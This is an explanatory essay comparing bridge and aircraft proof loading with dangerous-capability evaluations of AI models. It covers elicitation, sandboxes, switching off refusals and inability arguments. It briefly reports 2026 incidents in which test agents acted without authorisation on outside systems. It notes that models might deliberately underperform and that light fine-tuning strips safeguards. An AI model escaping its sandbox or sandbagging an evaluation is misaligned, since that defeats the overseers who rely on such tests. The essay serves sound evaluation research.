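# What Proof Loading and Destructive Testing in Engineering Can Teach Dangerous Capability Evaluation

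## Two kinds of test: structures under load and AI models given dangerous tasks

Engineers sometimes load a bridge, an aircraft or a pressure vessel well beyond normal use to find out what it can bear, and they arrange the test so that a break would hurt nobody. AI companies and government institutes now run comparable tests on AI models. They give a model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, lift many of the usual restrictions, and measure how far it gets. Both kinds of tester learn little from ordinary use. A bridge under light traffic can look the same whether it is far from its limit or close to it, and watching a chatbot help with homework reveals little about what it could do to a hospital's computers.

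### Proof tests and tests to failure

A proof test places a load above the normal service load, called the proof load, on a structure to show that the structure can carry it. The structure should survive and go back into use. Lantsoght, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure for bridges in *Stop Criteria for Flexure for Proof Load Testing of Reinforced Concrete Structures*. Engineers calculate a target load that represents the traffic in the design code, with a safety factor, and place it where they expect it to strain the bridge most. If the bridge carries the load without signs of distress, they have shown that it meets the code's strength requirements. If signs of distress appear before the target load is reached, they must stop the test, but the bridge may stay open to lighter traffic.

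Engineers use proof loading mostly when calculation is inadequate, for instance because nobody knows where the reinforcement is or how much strength an old structure has lost. About 70% of Europe's roughly 500,000 railway bridges are more than 50 years old, according to Bertola, Bhowmick and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge load testing for assessment*, and replacing every bridge at the end of its planned life would cost too much. Denmark classifies its road bridges by the weight of vehicle they can carry, up to 500 tonnes. To show that a bridge belongs in a given class, engineers can put the axle loads of that vehicle on the deck, together with a second standard vehicle, and measure how the bridge responds. Italian engineers commonly use dump trucks whose combined effect is greater than that of the vehicles waiting to cross. If the bridge passes, it may carry those vehicles for up to 60 days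 while engineers complete a conventional safety check.

A test to failure continues until the specimen breaks. In a familiar example, an aircraft manufacturer builds an airframe that will never fly, holds it in a steel frame and pulls the wings upward with hydraulic jacks until one snaps. Engineers then check their calculations against the load at which the wing broke and the place where the break began.

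Proof tests depend on tests to failure, because only a specimen loaded until it fails can show how early the warning signs appear. Lantsoght and colleagues studied which measurements should make engineers stop a proof test, using concrete beams that researchers had broken in the laboratory and a collapse test on an existing bridge.

### A dangerous capability evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help somebody make a biological weapon. Two accounts by practitioners describe how these evaluations are run. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is by UK AISI, the British government body now named the AI Security Institute, and *Frontier Capability Assessments* is by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

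Testers start with the harm they fear. With outside experts, they write down the steps a particular kind of attacker would take to cause it and identify the ones that stop most people today. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill is dangerous only if it weakens one of those obstacles. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a novice would still lack centrifuges. The same model can therefore add little to the risk from a novice and much more to the risk from a state that already has the plant and staff.

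Next, the testers need a task to represent the harm, since they can't let a model attack a real power grid. In cybersecurity, they usually use a "capture the flag" exercise. In the evaluations Anthropic describes in an assessment of its own models, the model received a fictional scenario, a target machine and an instruction to retrieve a secret, the flag, from it. In biology, the task may be a set of written questions or laboratory work on something harmless.

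This choice matters a great deal. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the practical work in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed its several stages. The studies differ in more than the task, so they do not contradict each other. But a tester who had run only the written exercise would have been far more worried.

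Testers then set up the model. On its own, a language model produces text. To see what it can do over hours of work, they make it into an agent, which is a model that takes many steps by itself with tools. Software around the model, called scaffolding, passes its commands to a computer, feeds back the results and helps it recover from errors. Testers also try to get the best performance out of the model, a process called elicitation. They reword the prompts, adjust settings, improve the tools, allow more computation or repeated attempts, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker they have in mind. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, and to leave some room for techniques that appear after release. But if testers tune the model on the same tasks that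 they later score, the result will overstate its ability, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

An affordance is a means of acting that the test gives the model, such as a command line, internet access, an email account or money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) arranges existing tests on a scale. The scale starts with tests in which the model can only write text, moves through fixed sets of tools and then open-ended ones that include running code, and ends with agents that plan over many steps and keep a memory between sessions. One benchmark on the scale, AgentHarm, provides 104 artificial tools. A test's position on the scale affects its result, because a model that behaves safely when it can only write may behave unsafely once it can act.

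It also affects what the test could damage, so agents normally work inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting other systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the model's commands, restrict what code it can run and limit its effects on the outside world. OpenAI also turns off internet access for some tasks. A sandbox provides some of the protection that distance and barriers provide around a wing test, but it has to contain an agent that can look for a way out.

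Scoring is simplest for capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent either produces the right flag or does not in each run (one attempt at one task). UK AISI has a second language model grade written answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote, and it calibrates that grader with human experts' scores. A score means little until testers compare it with a baseline, such as the performance of specialists, of novices without the model, or of an earlier model. If a novice with the model's help still performs well below an expert on the key tasks, the Frontier Model Forum treats that as evidence that the obstacle remains.

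The last step is the decision, and several developers have published thresholds for it in advance, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A threshold is a capability that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, some of these frameworks call for particular safeguards or security measures, and others call for a second assessment of the overall risk with protections in place. Testers rarely spend the same effort on every model. UK AISI starts with automated tests that take a few days. If a result is worrying or surprising, experts examine the model more closely, which can take several weeks.

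The word "fail" is confusing when comparing the two fields, because a bridge that fails has broken, while a model that fails a dangerous capability evaluation is probably safe as far as that danger goes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti for this point about models. A model that passes, however, is not necessarily dangerous. It is clearer to say that a structure breaks and that a model does or does not complete the task.

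### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Released models usually have safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, filters on what users send and receive, and monitoring for misuse. Testers often turn these off for capability tests, mainly because a model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same low score as one that can't. The Frontier Model Forum points out that even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or a little extra training. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing only.

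*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. Testing without refusals removes part of that bias. OpenAI also says it runs its cybersecurity evaluations with fewer protections than its public products have because it uses the results to decide which protections a released model needs.

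Engineers do much the same when they test a pressure vessel. They disable the relief valve, because a working valve would let the pressure escape before the vessel reached the test level. This is accepted practice, but everyone in the building knows the valve is shut, and the engineers fill the vessel with water where they can, because water under pressure stores far less energy than gas. The AI tester is in a less comfortable position, because the protections are off when someone instructs the model to attack a computer, and the model has the tools to do it.

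Both fields have to provoke dangerous behaviour to measure it, and in both the test itself can do harm. For AI, this risk stopped being theoretical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed evaluations in which agents had acted without authorisation on systems outside the test (OpenAI and Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Engineers have long experience of planning for the specimen to break, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies when the specimen is an AI model that can act on the test.

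### Earlier comparisons with other industries

Several groups have looked to older industries for lessons on AI testing, mostly about rules and institutions. Microsoft gathered experts from eight fields, including civil aviation, nuclear energy, medicines and bank stress testing, and set out the first lessons in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* in June 2025. The experts agreed that every testing regime trades safety against other aims such as speed and innovation. Aviation and nuclear energy rely on strict tests before use, which give strong assurance but adapt slowly. Cybersecurity and banking, where what is tested is closely tied to a changing environment, use tests more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft proposed that AI testers define exactly what they measure and why, standardise how they measure it, and make the results easier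 for decision-makers to interpret. Microsoft published a white paper with recommendations for policymakers in August.

In the aviation study in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp stresses how closely aircraft tests are tied to regulation. Manufacturers test partly to develop a design, but also to show an authority that the design meets a written standard and that each finished aircraft matches the design. AI has little that corresponds to that standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which takes clinical research and civil aviation as its models, acknowledges that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard, and adds that AI capabilities change quickly enough to make any audit before release a moving target.

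In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They call for measurements that track real-world performance, improve over time and have the support of well-funded institutions. They mention how to keep a test itself from doing harm, citing staged drug trials and aircraft that engineers first test in simulation, but do not develop the point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists safety buffers among the tools from biosafety and nuclear safety that could apply to AI.

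*A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) offers the nearest thing to a comparison with destructive testing when it contrasts car crash tests with trials of self-driving systems on public roads. In a crash test, researchers drive a car by remote control into a barrier with a dummy inside. This is a good model for the problem because it destroys the car without hurting anyone. However, the paper draws a lesson about money and liability, which is that carmakers invested in crash tests because of legal and customer pressure.

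Nobody seems to have compared AI evaluation with proof loading specifically. The comparison is worth making because the 2026 incidents arose from how testers ran their tests, while the earlier comparisons deal mainly with who should test and to what standard.

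## What a passed test proves

When a bridge carries a proof load, engineers can rule out that it was too weak to bear that load. The test doesn't make the bridge stronger, and most of its value comes from ruling out this weakness. An evaluator usually can't draw an equally firm conclusion when a model does not complete a dangerous task.

### The strengths that survival rules out

Before the test nobody knows the exact strength of the bridge, so engineers describe it with a probability distribution. Call the strength R. Let f(r) be the density of the distribution at strength r, and let F(r) be the chance that R is below r. Then put a load q on the bridge. If R is below q, the bridge breaks. If R is above q, it survives, and survival removes everything below q from the distribution. The part above q keeps its shape, but it held only 1 − F(q) of the probability, so engineers divide by that amount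 to bring the total back to one:

new density at r = f(r) / (1 − F(q)) for r above q, and 0 for r below q

F(q) is also the chance of breaking the bridge in the test.

Suppose the bridge's strength, R, is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, in some unit of load. The heaviest load in service is independent of R and also normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The margin, R minus the load, then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 18 (the square root of 15² + 10²). The bridge fails in service if the margin is negative, which has a probability of about 0.0028, or 1 in 360.

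Now engineers apply a proof load of 80, which has a 9% chance of breaking the bridge. If the bridge survives, they calculate the chance that the service load exceeds its strength, averaged over the updated strength distribution. That chance is about 0.00006, or 1 in 17,000.

Surviving the test makes failure in service nearly fifty times less likely, although the expected strength rises only from 100 to about 103. Almost all of the original risk came from the possibility that the bridge's strength was below 80, which the test has ruled out. But the test is wasteful, because about 97% of the bridges that a load of 80 would break would have survived in service. That is a good reason to stop a test at the first signs of distress. A load of 60 would break the bridge only 0.4% of the time, but surviving it would lower the chance of failure in service only to about 0.0016.

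A pass proves little if the bridge was unlikely to break under the test load. *Reliability of I-girder PC bridges through proof load testing* (Addonizio, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) models a 1960s concrete viaduct in southern Italy, using traffic data from the Netherlands. Before any test, the viaduct's estimated annual chance of failure was about 1 in 90,000. Surviving the full traffic load in the European design code hardly changed that estimate, because the load was 4.7 standard deviations below the viaduct's mean strength. One and a half times that load had about a 1 in 430 chance of breaking the viaduct, but surviving it lowered the estimated annual chance of failure to roughly 1 in 3 million.

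### Ageing bridges, missing drawings and untested spans

Researchers first treated a successful proof test as a "cut-off" of the strength distribution in 1984 and 1985, according to *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing* (de Vries, 2026). The simple version assumes one object with a fixed strength and a known distribution. Dutch and Danish researchers have since relaxed each assumption.

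De Vries considers a hypothetical concrete slab bridge from 1960 that slowly loses strength while its traffic gets heavier. The target is an annual chance of failure of at most about 1 in 30,000, in line with Dutch requirements for existing motorway bridges. Without a test, the bridge misses the target from around 2020. If it survives a proof load that year, it meets the target for ten more years, and surviving a second, heavier load in 2030 adds another ten. Engineers could apply the heavier load in 2020 to cover both decades, but they would be more likely to break the bridge. A pass is therefore valid only for a limited time, which depends on changes in both the traffic and the concrete.

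If the calculation leaves out decay and traffic growth, a bridge's estimated reliability rises slowly over time, because every year without a collapse is evidence of strength. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability assessment of existing reinforced concrete bridges and viaducts*, describe every passing truck as a sort of proof load test.

A bridge's survival is evidence about more than its strength. The bridge may have carried the load because its steel is better than engineers assumed, because the deck weighs less than they thought, or because their formula for strength is too cautious. De Vries therefore updates every uncertain quantity that persists from year to year, instead of only truncating the strength distribution.

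If the drawings are missing, engineers may have no credible distribution to start from. They can rely only on the load that the bridge carried, which is the approach behind the American bridge manual. This is conservative but ignores whatever else they know. De Vries prefers a Bayesian method, which starts from a distribution as vague as the engineers' knowledge and narrows it as evidence comes in. Addonizio and colleagues cite Danish researchers who have used each approach, Christensen and colleagues for the cut-off and Schmidt, Kapoor and their colleagues for Bayesian updating.

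How the bridge behaves under load can also count as evidence. In *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing*, De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues combined survival of the load with measurements such as crack widths, interpreted using laboratory tests and calculations. This let them reduce the test load by 20% and 25% in two case studies.

Testing one component, or one way of failing, does not show how reliable the whole bridge is, as de Vries and colleagues point out. Closing a road to test every span is rarely practical either. De Vries's dissertation treats the spans as members of one population, so a tested span is evidence about the untested ones to the extent that they are alike. Engineers raise the test load to make up for the remaining uncertainty.

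### A lower bound where safety needs an upper one

A proof test gives a lower bound on a bridge's strength, which is what the engineer needs, because a bridge is dangerous when it is too weak. A capability test also gives a lower bound, since a model that breaks into the test network can do at least that much. But a model is dangerous when it is too capable, so arguing that it is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing requires an upper bound on its ability.

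This kind of claim is called an inability argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists it among the usual foundations of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of models. Yet under the same framework, if a model scores low enough on automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that the point of testing is to establish an upper bound, and argued that evaluators can do so.

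*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. In one case, changing only the scaffolding raised a model's score on a set of software flaws from 5% to 71%.

A beam raises no such problem, because under load it resists with all the strength it has. What a model does depends on the prompt, the tools and the time it gets. The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Let p be the evaluator's initial probability that the model has a dangerous ability, and let d be the chance that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. If the model does not complete the task, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

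p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability that a model has the ability starts at 30%, it falls to 18% when the model fails a test with an even chance of revealing the ability, and to 4% when the test has a 90% chance. It reaches zero only if that chance, d, is 100%. A proof test meets this condition because a bridge weaker than the load always breaks. The bridge's survival therefore rules out any strength below the test load, whereas a model's failure only makes it less likely that the model has the ability.

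Evaluators seldom know d. They also cannot safely assume that ten unsuccessful runs are ten times as informative as one, because a bad prompt or missing tool that stops the model the first time will probably stop it the next nine times.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general proof of the asymmetry, based on which inputs an agent can tell apart. Somebody with normal colour vision can answer a colour test as though they were colour-blind, but a colour-blind person can't reliably sort cards whose colours look the same to them. Similarly, a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can answer as though it did not, while a model that draws coarser ones will reveal this if the evaluator tries the right inputs. A pass therefore establishes only a minimum level of ability. Pressing the model harder does not help when it draws finer distinctions than its evaluator,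 though using an evaluator that can draw finer distinctions might. The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for completing a task. It still makes explicit that inability arguments based on behaviour alone assume the model is not deliberately underperforming.

Published research is a poor source of upper bounds on what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and that the gap was growing. Yet about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that does not say how the researchers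 elicited the capability is a claim about one test configuration. They did not repeat the experiments with better models, so they do not show that any particular negative result is wrong.

### When an easier task tells little about a harder one

Proof loading also assumes that loads of the same kind, applied in the same place, have an order, so a bridge that carries 80 would also have carried 60. This second premise is so obvious that engineers hardly need to state it.

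If tasks had a fixed order of difficulty, evaluators could rule out the hard version of a dangerous task once a model failed an easy version. Models do not closely follow the order that human experience suggests. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models did small tasks that economists use to make experimental subjects exert themselves. The models averaged 100% on adding numbers and 27% on counting zeros, though economists have traditionally considered adding more demanding. An evaluator who started with counting zeros and stopped at the low score would have badly underestimated the models' arithmetic.

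*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a related result from simple predictors trained on a model's internal activity, recorded before it began to answer. The predictors estimated how hard humans would find a question quite accurately (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87), but were less accurate about how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). The model's activity contains a good measure of human difficulty, which differs from the model's own chance of success.

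The unevenness in AI abilities has a pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares AI systems on eight broad abilities and finds that they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, even where their overall levels differ. Language and memory for facts are among the strongest abilities, and planning actions is among the weakest. Evaluators might therefore do better to order tasks by how well earlier models did on them than by how hard humans find them. But an average score on a broad ability gives little assurance about whether a model can carry out a particular attack, and the order could change with the next model.

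Even a bridge slab that carries a heavy load at midspan may be too weak in shear near its supports, and de Vries' example covers only bending at midspan. But mechanics gives engineers a fairly short list of the ways a slab can break, and loads and strengths can be ranked within each one. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an agent might get into a computer network.

### Arguing for an upper bound anyway

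Evaluators still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so they look for indirect evidence of a limit to its capabilities. For example, they can check how its performance changes with effort. If a model hardly improves when given ten times as much computation, it may have reached its limit.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But on the same benchmark, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that while most models levelled off within about 50 tool uses, DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. An evaluator who stopped at 200 because the other models had levelled off would have missed DeepSeek's later gains.

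A flat curve can also be an artefact of the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave models inference budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores in several areas, including cybersecurity and mathematics, kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of a long history.

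That last problem can make the curve go down. Agents in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) lost correct answers they had found earlier, because the accumulated history interfered with their reasoning. The decline comes from using computation badly, and an attacker could use it differently. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents continued to improve from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank, and beyond a certain point starting a fresh session was more efficient than extending the old one. A plateau is thus evidence that one method has reached its limit. It would be stronger evidence of the model's own limit if several quite different methods levelled off at the same score.

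Another approach is to test for a precursor, a weaker ability that the model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes tests that can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though a high score does not establish that it has. This reasoning is sound if the precursor really is necessary. It is not enough for the precursor to be easier, because models are uneven and may fail an easy task but manage a harder one. For example, an agent that can't count zeros by reading may write a short program to count them, and then carry out an attack that needs the count.

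Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly misses the standard on every component skill may still reach it by learning from what it sees during the task. They are even more sceptical about using precursors to forecast the next model, because the precursor and the dangerous ability may appear together, or so close together that both arrive between two scheduled tests. A precursor test deserves more weight as evidence about an existing model than as a forecast, provided that evaluators can defend the claim that the dangerous ability requires the precursor.

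In the most promising argument, evaluators try to get more out of the model than any attacker could, rather than find its absolute limit. If they can't make it produce the dangerous behavior, they infer that attackers can't either. This restores the form of a proof test, with elicitation as the load, since a model that withstands heavy effort should withstand less. OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers could achieve, using its strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a low-refusal version of the model.

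Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse by people. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as further training on dangerous tasks, but only while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay secret. Once somebody publishes or steals the weights, attackers can gain nearly the same advantages. States may match the evaluators anyway, and what states can do is classified. The argument also gives little reassurance about a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator drew out.

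A passed test can also become outdated, even though a model's weights do not deteriorate. Dutch engineers estimate future loads from sensors that weigh passing trucks, and in de Vries' example traffic grows by less than half a percent a year. Evaluators have no comparable data for predicting what future attackers will do, and those attackers will have months or years to improve on the techniques available on the day of the test.

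Companies could at least explain why they think their effort is sufficient. This is one of the 65 criteria Stelling and colleagues used to score the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Across all the criteria, the median score was 18% and the highest was 34%.

When none of these arguments is strong enough, a developer can presume that the model has the ability. Similarly, an engineer who can't show that a bridge can carry heavy trucks may restrict it to lighter ones without having shown that it is weak. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible response to a missing upper bound, though it becomes more burdensome as models improve and evaluators can rule out less. In August 2026, OpenAI spent several days on internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, then an unreleased model. It announced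 on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at "critical", the highest level in its framework.

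## How far beyond normal use to test

Engineers usually set a test load by estimating the heaviest load a structure will meet in service and multiplying it by a factor. The test load needs to be heavy enough to give useful evidence of strength without breaking structures that would have served for decades.

### Aircraft: half as much again

In American rules for large passenger aircraft, the limit load is the largest load engineers expect in service, and the ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes can therefore pass a test at 150 tonnes even if it ends up permanently bent and unusable, as long as it holds for three seconds.

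The rule depends on the 100-tonne figure being accurate. Manufacturers must check their methods of predicting loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show the methods are reliable. They may rely on calculation alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown that calculation works. The wording of the 1.5 rule dates from 1970, and *Factor of safety* in the Code of Federal Regulations still used it in February 2026.

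The 1.5 factor of safety for aircraft came from flight experience, not from statistics. Designers had previously used different load factors for each type of aircraft, and engineers noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, the US Air Corps adopted the factor in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. It stayed in use as speeds rose and flight data accumulated.

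The safety factor is mainly meant to cover loads above the limit and the extra bending they cause. It also covers parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Mistakes in the analysis, weak material and misdrilled holes need their own controls, but Zipay and colleagues, who worked on NASA spacecraft, have often seen engineers rely on the factor to cover almost anything.

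Loads above the limit do occur. In 1966, turbulence over Gotemba, Japan, subjected a Boeing 707 to a gust load well beyond its design limit, and the aircraft broke up. In 1985, a Boeing 747 survived a fall of 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity.

### American bridges: 1.4 times a reference truck

The US Manual for Bridge Evaluation sets the target proof load for a bridge at 1.4 times a standard traffic load, including an allowance for the bounce of moving vehicles. Engineers raise the 1.4 by 15% if a single loaded lane governs the result, and by 10% each if the bridge has no alternative path for the load, has details where one fracture could bring it down, or is in poor condition. They lower it by 5% after an in-depth inspection, by another 5% if calculations already give the bridge an adequate rating, and by 10% or 15% if few trucks use it.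 They sum these percentages before applying them, so for a bridge in poor condition with no alternative load path and a recent in-depth inspection, the factor rises by 15% to 1.61.

De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2023), in *Proof Load Testing Method by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials*, traced the 1.4 to a report from 1993 and reproduced its calculation. The report considers a two-lane bridge with an 18-metre span and a reference truck of about 33 tonnes. According to a traffic survey, the heaviest load in two years would average 1.65 times the effect of that truck, less 15% because the two lanes share the load. The calculation compares this traffic with the strength that a passed test demonstrates. De Vries and colleagues express the results as a reliability index, the number of standard deviations between the average safety margin and zero, which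 converts to these probabilities:

| Proof-load factor | Chance that traffic exceeds the bridge's strength within two years |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 in 10 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 34 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 170 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1.6 | 1 in 12,000 |

The manual uses a factor of 1.4 because it matched the level of risk that American practice already accepted for existing bridges. But the calculation assumes the bridge is 12% stronger than the test demonstrated, which de Vries and colleagues call speculative. Without that assumption, the same calculation gives a risk of about 1 in 7 at that factor. This is too pessimistic, since it treats every bridge that passes as having no strength beyond what the test demonstrated, but it shows how much of the calculated safety came from one assumption.

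The factor also depends on the reference load it multiplies. De Vries and colleagues repeated the analysis with an improved model and Dutch traffic data. With the old reference truck, the required factor rose with span length, because a long bridge carries several vehicles at once and the reference load includes only one. With a newer American load model that adds the surrounding traffic, the factor stayed nearly constant. It was much lower with the European model, whose axles are about twice as heavy. Fu and Tang (1995), in *Risk-Based Proof-Load Requirements for Bridge Evaluation*, had already complained that these factors varied between codes and had a poorly documented basis.

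### A Danish load set from traffic alone

Many methods for choosing a proof load start with an estimate of the bridge's strength, which engineers often lack when the drawings are missing. Christensen, Damsgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability-Based Proof Load Factors for Assessment of Bridges*, leave strength out. If a bridge has carried the proof load undamaged, traffic can break it only by exceeding that load. They therefore choose the proof load so that

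P(heaviest traffic load in a year > proof load) = target probability of failure

The Danish target for a bridge's annual probability of failure is one in a million if the bridge would bend visibly before it broke, and one in ten million if the failure would be sudden and brittle.

Christensen and colleagues give the example of a class of special transport vehicle that weighs 109 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, and crosses a bridge 100 times a year. The heaviest vehicle to cross in a year has a 2% chance of exceeding about 127 tonnes, and an allowance for bounce raises this load to about 159 tonnes. They then simulated 100 million years of traffic, with random variation in weight, bounce and the accuracy of the load model, and adjusted the proof load until traffic exceeded it in only one year in a million. The resulting proof load was 194 tonnes, which is 1.22 times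 the 159-tonne load and 1.78 times the average vehicle weight.

In December 2020 they used the method on a 6.5-metre concrete bridge between the towns of Assens and Nørre Aaby. Only part of such a vehicle fits on a bridge this short, so they calculated that three axle loads of 27.8 tonnes would bend it as much as the full set, and raised them to 31 tonnes for extra safety. The test allowed the road authority to move the bridge into the higher class.

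The method tends to require a heavier test load than a method that includes an estimate of the bridge's strength. It also doesn't estimate how likely the test is to break the bridge, so engineers have to watch closely for damage as they add weight. The method benefits from Danish law, which requires very heavy vehicles to have a permit and an approved route. This keeps overloading rare and lets the engineers assume that vehicle weights vary little.

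### The F-111: cold instead of more weight

In 1969 an F-111, a swing-wing American strike aircraft, lost a wing because a fatigue crack had grown from an undetected flaw, according to Wanhill, Molent and Barter. Mills, Clark and colleagues (2001), in *Review of F-111 Structural Materials*, blame the aircraft's early failures on the uneven toughness (resistance to fracture from a crack) of its high-strength steel. In the least tough parts, a short crack was enough to cause fracture, which in practice limited the aircraft's life to several hundred flight hours.

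Inspectors couldn't reliably find cracks that small, so the US Air Force used a proof test to find them. A part breaks when a crack reaches a critical length of about

(1/π) × (K / (Yσ))²

where K is the toughness, σ is the stress and Y depends on the shape and position of the crack. Engineers can shorten the critical length by raising the stress or by lowering the toughness, and cold makes this steel more brittle. Suppose cooling reduced the toughness by 30%. The critical length would fall by half, because 0.7 squared is 0.49. To get the same effect in a warm hangar, engineers would have to raise the stress by 43%, which might permanently bend sound parts.

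A crack too small to matter in service therefore breaks the part in the cold test. If the part survives, any remaining crack must be shorter than the critical length at the test temperature, and engineers can calculate how long it would take to grow to a dangerous size. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, advises engineers to assume the highest plausible toughness when they work out which cracks the test would have caught, because an unusually tough part could pass with a longer crack in it.

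*Strain Surveys of Fuel Flow Vent Hole Number 13 and Stiffener Runout Number 2* (Watters, 1997) gives the test conditions for the Australian fleet. Engineers cooled the aircraft to −40 °C, then applied loads equivalent to −2.4 g and +7.33 g with the wings swept back 56 degrees, and −3.0 g and +7.33 g with the wings at 26 degrees. Here g is the acceleration of gravity, and a positive load bends the wing upward. These were approximately the limit loads, so the extra severity came from the cold. According to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, the American aircraft were tested every 1,000 flight hours.

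The test did break aircraft. In December 1991, the box joining the wings of an EF-111A, a radar-jamming version of the F-111, broke during a cold proof test in California, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Occurrence # 217639*, which relies on unofficial sources. Nobody died. Mills and colleagues report no further structural failures in flight after the recovery programme, although that programme also included better inspection.

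The proof test also did some harm. Watters found that the loads stretched the steel around a fuel vent hole past the point where it springs back. The stress left behind was the main cause of later fatigue cracks there, so engineers had to account for the test when calculating how often to inspect.

The Air Force used other test conditions to find other defects. It pressurised an engine casing for the B-1A bomber to twice its operating pressure to find flaws in the welds, and held a load on C-141 landing gear for 500 hours to bring out damage from trapped hydrogen. Chilling the B-52D's aluminium wings would have helped little, because temperature hardly affects the toughness of aluminium.

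### Elicitation as the load on a model

Giving a model extra tools, time and attempts makes a capability test more severe, much as adding weight does in a bridge test. Removing the model's refusals or training it for the dangerous task is more like testing the F-111 in a cold chamber, because it brings out something that ordinary use might not.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of stripping the safeguards from models with downloadable weights. One method was to train the models on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The paper estimated "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answered by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. The gap between the original and stripped versions grew with model size in both families tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5,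 since larger models have more knowledge for their refusals to withhold.

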